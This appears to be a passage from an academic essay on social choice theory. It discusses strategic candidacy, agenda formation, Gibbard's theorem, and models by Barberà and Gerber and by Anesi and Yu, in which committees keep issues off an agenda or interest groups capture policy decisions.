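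A candidate d who prefers a to c will therefore stay out, although every voter prefers d to a. Nobody else wants to change their decision, provided b also prefers a to c. If c leaves, a still wins, and if b leaves, c wins. Dutta and colleagues found that, in general, free entry adds possible winners to those in the Banks set, but none from outside the Smith set.

### The concession about candidacy

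Savaglio and Vannucci cite strategic candidacy as a case where structural and strategic manipulation may be impossible to separate. They are right, and the problem affects their own co-majority rule when a group uses it to elect someone. With the voters from the original cycle, x, y and z tie, and x wins if the group breaks ties alphabetically. If y withdraws, z beats x by two votes to one. So y will withdraw if y prefers z to x.

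The group could instead collect full rankings before anyone may withdraw and count them only once, as in Vannucci's parallel model. In the nine-voter election, a would then stay ahead of b by four first places to three whether or not c withdrew. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the group now uses the voters' opinions of someone who isn't running. More generally, a single Borda count with fixed tie-breaking satisfies unanimity, has no dictator, and gives no candidate a reason to withdraw.

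Counting once has a drawback, however. After c leaves the nine-voter election, the group elects a even though a majority prefers b, the only other candidate left. As before, manipulation is also possible at an earlier stage, because b wins if c stays off the list of potential candidates.

The concession matters less when the alternatives are policies. A constitution can keep a proposal to aid all schools on the ballot even if the proposal's supporters would rather drop it, but it can hardly force a person to serve in office. So Savaglio and Vannucci's approach suits referendums and budgets better than elections.

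### Putting the agenda inside the game

Candidacy is one case of the earlier point about the boundary of the game: what counts as structural manipulation in a model of the voting stage alone is an ordinary move in a model that includes the agenda stage. Let p stand for everyone's proposals or decisions to run, and let α(p) be the agenda they produce. Write g_B for the voting game form on an agenda B, and m for the ballots. The combined game form is

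G(p, m) = g_B(m), where B = α(p).

If c withdraws, the voting game g_B changes but G does not.

This doesn't mean that c has misreported anything. Strategic manipulation, as defined earlier, requires a false message, and c's ranking of the candidates doesn't determine an honest answer to the question "will you run?" Candidate stability simply treats running as the default. Proposals are even harder to judge, since a member who says nothing about a good policy hasn't necessarily lied. Changes to the agenda are therefore moves in the larger game, but they count as lies only if the modeller specifies which proposals are honest.

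Gibbard's theorem on game forms doesn't rely on a concept of honesty, so it applies to G directly. If at least three outcomes are possible and participants may have any preferences, either one participant controls the outcome or someone lacks a dominant strategy for some preferences. Dividing the decision into an agenda stage and a voting stage can't avoid this. Even if honest voting is dominant for every fixed agenda, a participant's best proposal still depends on what others propose.

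Restricting preferences can help with both stages. Suppose any member of the budget committee with peaks at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 million may propose any amount, and the committee adopts the Condorcet winner among the proposals. The member whose peak is 5 million can propose that amount and be sure it wins, whatever else is on the agenda. The committee must also accept only single-peaked ballots, or a voter could create a false cycle.

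### Where the regress stops

As the schools committee showed, even the larger game has rules that come from outside it. If the members vote on those rules, that vote needs rules of its own. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, mention a 2015 model by Eguia and Shepsle in which members of an assembly choose the bargaining procedure before they form an agenda. Such a model explains how the procedure is chosen but takes the rules for choosing it as given.

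Vannucci replies that a separate procedure settles the admissible set. This stops the regress, since every real decision has a finite number of stages. But it prevents manipulation only if the people who run the separate procedure can't foresee the coming vote or don't care about its result. A parliament that adopted its rule decades ago nearly meets this condition, but the members of a nominating committee that meets a week before the election are still players in the larger game, even if the constitution calls their work separate.

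A constitution can also describe the admissible alternatives in general terms instead of listing them. If it admits any whole number of pounds up to ten million, nobody can remove £5 million from the options. But voters can't rank ten million amounts one by one, let alone every citizen who could stand for office, so the difficulty is now in choosing a manageable agenda. Single-peaked preferences solve this problem for amounts of money, since each voter only has to report a peak, the amount they most prefer, but someone still has to make a shorter list of candidates.

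### Agendas made from proposals

In 1969, residents of Fort William and Port Arthur voted in a referendum on a name for the city their merger would create. Lang and colleagues recount that officials took suggestions from residents and put both "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead" on the ballot. The Lakehead vote split between the two, and "Thunder Bay" won.

People who foresee such effects will choose their proposals carefully. In Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's model of agenda formation, participants add alternatives one at a time until nobody wants to add another. According to Barberà and Gerber, the possible outcomes under a Pareto-efficient voting rule are the same as if every alternative were on the agenda.

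Barberà and Gerber reach a very different conclusion by separating issues from the positions a group may take on them. In their model, an issue that nobody raises stays undecided, which differs from a proposal being voted down. Everyone prefers winning on an issue to leaving it open, and leaving it open to losing. Members add issues one at a time and foresee what others will add later.

In a small example that fits their model, three members could raise three motions, and the committee would decide each one by a separate majority vote. Member 1 opposes only motion 1, member 2 only motion 2, and member 3 only motion 3, so each motion would pass by two votes to one. A motion that passes is worth 1 to each supporter and −3 to its opponent. An undecided motion is worth 0 to everyone.

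| Agenda | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Motions 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

We can solve the game by working backwards. Once motions 1 and 2 are on the agenda, members 1 and 2 both gain by adding motion 3. If only motion 1 is on the agenda, member 1 gains by adding another, knowing that the remaining one will then be added too. The same holds whichever motion comes first. Any proposal therefore leads to all three motions passing, which leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had proposed anything. So the members propose nothing, even though each motion has a majority.

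Nobody lies in this example, and nobody could gain by lying in any of the three votes, because a majority vote on a single motion is strategy-proof. This is true for every agenda, yet the members' fear of what others might propose still determines what the group does.

Barberà and Gerber prove that almost any set of issues can stay off the agenda in this way. The set can't consist of a single issue, because any voter who would win on the last open issue can safely raise it. With an odd number of voters and simple majority, it can't consist of exactly two issues either, because the majorities on those issues share at least one voter, who gains by raising both. Three majorities need not share a voter, as the example shows. All issues reach the agenda if the voting rule is Pareto efficient and every voter finds an undecided issue almost as bad as a lost one.

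The order of votes can also affect what people propose. In another of Barberà and Gerber's examples, three members of a society can nominate either or both of two people for membership. If both are nominated, the members vote on the four possible results by the amendment procedure. Under some orders, far-sighted members would then elect neither nominee, which all three members like less than having no nominations. If one person were nominated, someone would nominate the other, so nobody nominates anyone. Under other orders, the vote would give one member their favourite result, so that member makes sure both people are nominated.

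A chair who controls only the order of votes can therefore keep an issue off the agenda. *Deciding on what to decide* (Barberà and Gerber, 2022) repeats this conclusion for a model in which only some voters set the agenda.

Some committees start voting before their agenda is complete. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, model a committee that keeps voting on proposals to amend a default policy, and stops when the members who may make proposals can't or won't change it. Proposing and voting alternate until the end, so a designer could never take the agenda as given.

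### Closing one channel at a time

*No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) examines what happens to pressure from special-interest groups when an institution becomes immune to agenda manipulation. Although this pressure differs from misreporting by voters, the result still bears on divide-and-conquer, because it concerns whether a designer can deal with one channel of influence and leave the other for later.

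In their model, a committee chooses one policy in each of an unlimited number of periods. Its far-sighted members vote through a fixed series of two-way choices. They are unsure how good the policies are and learn about a policy only by trying it. A member's ranking of two policies changes only if the committee's assessment of at least one of them changes.

Anesi and Yu call the committee's decisions agenda-independent if, whatever the members have learned, every such series of votes gives the same result. With an odd number of members, this means there is always a Condorcet winner. A group "captures" the process when it makes its favourite policy more likely in one or more periods, by whatever means. Decisions are prone to capture if, for any such policy and any date, capture never reduces the chance that the committee has used the policy at least a given number of times by then, and increases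 it in some cases.

Anesi and Yu prove that agenda-independent decisions are always prone to capture, and they illustrate why with a three-period example. Suppose the committee would choose y, then x, then x again, but a group forces it to choose x first. Since y was the Condorcet winner at the start, it still beats every untried policy, so the committee chooses either x or y next. If it chooses x, the group already has the two periods of x it would have had anyway. If it chooses y, the committee has tried x and y once each, as it would have without interference, so it chooses x in the third period. Either way, the group ends up with at least as many periods of x as it would have had without interfering.

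Without a Condorcet winner, the group's intervention can backfire. In Anesi and Yu's numerical example, three members start with the same rankings as the three-voter cycle. Policy x is safe, while y and z are risky, and the agenda initially leads to y. An interest group wants z. In one possible state of the world, this is what happens:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
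| No interference | y | z | z |
| The group forces z in period 1 | z | x | x |

If the committee tries y first, the disappointing result makes z the Condorcet winner in period 2, and the agenda keeps leading to z after that. If the group forces an early trial of z, member 3 learns enough to prefer x to z, and x becomes the Condorcet winner. Because x is safe, the committee learns nothing new from choosing it and never changes its mind.

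Anesi and Yu conclude that every decision process in their framework is open to at least one of the two kinds of manipulation. This result is limited, because being prone to capture means only that a group able to exert influence would benefit from it in the long run, not that such a group exists or that influence is easy to exert. If a committee makes only one decision, a group can't lose by forcing through its favourite policy, so the theorem adds something only when a committee decides repeatedly and learns from the results.

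Within those limits, the theorem gives a reason to judge the protections together. A stable majority protects a committee from a chair who changes the order of votes, but it also lets a lobbyist push a policy through without fear that it will soon be overturned. A committee that has relied on an unpredictable agenda to discourage lobbying will need another defence once the agenda becomes predictable.
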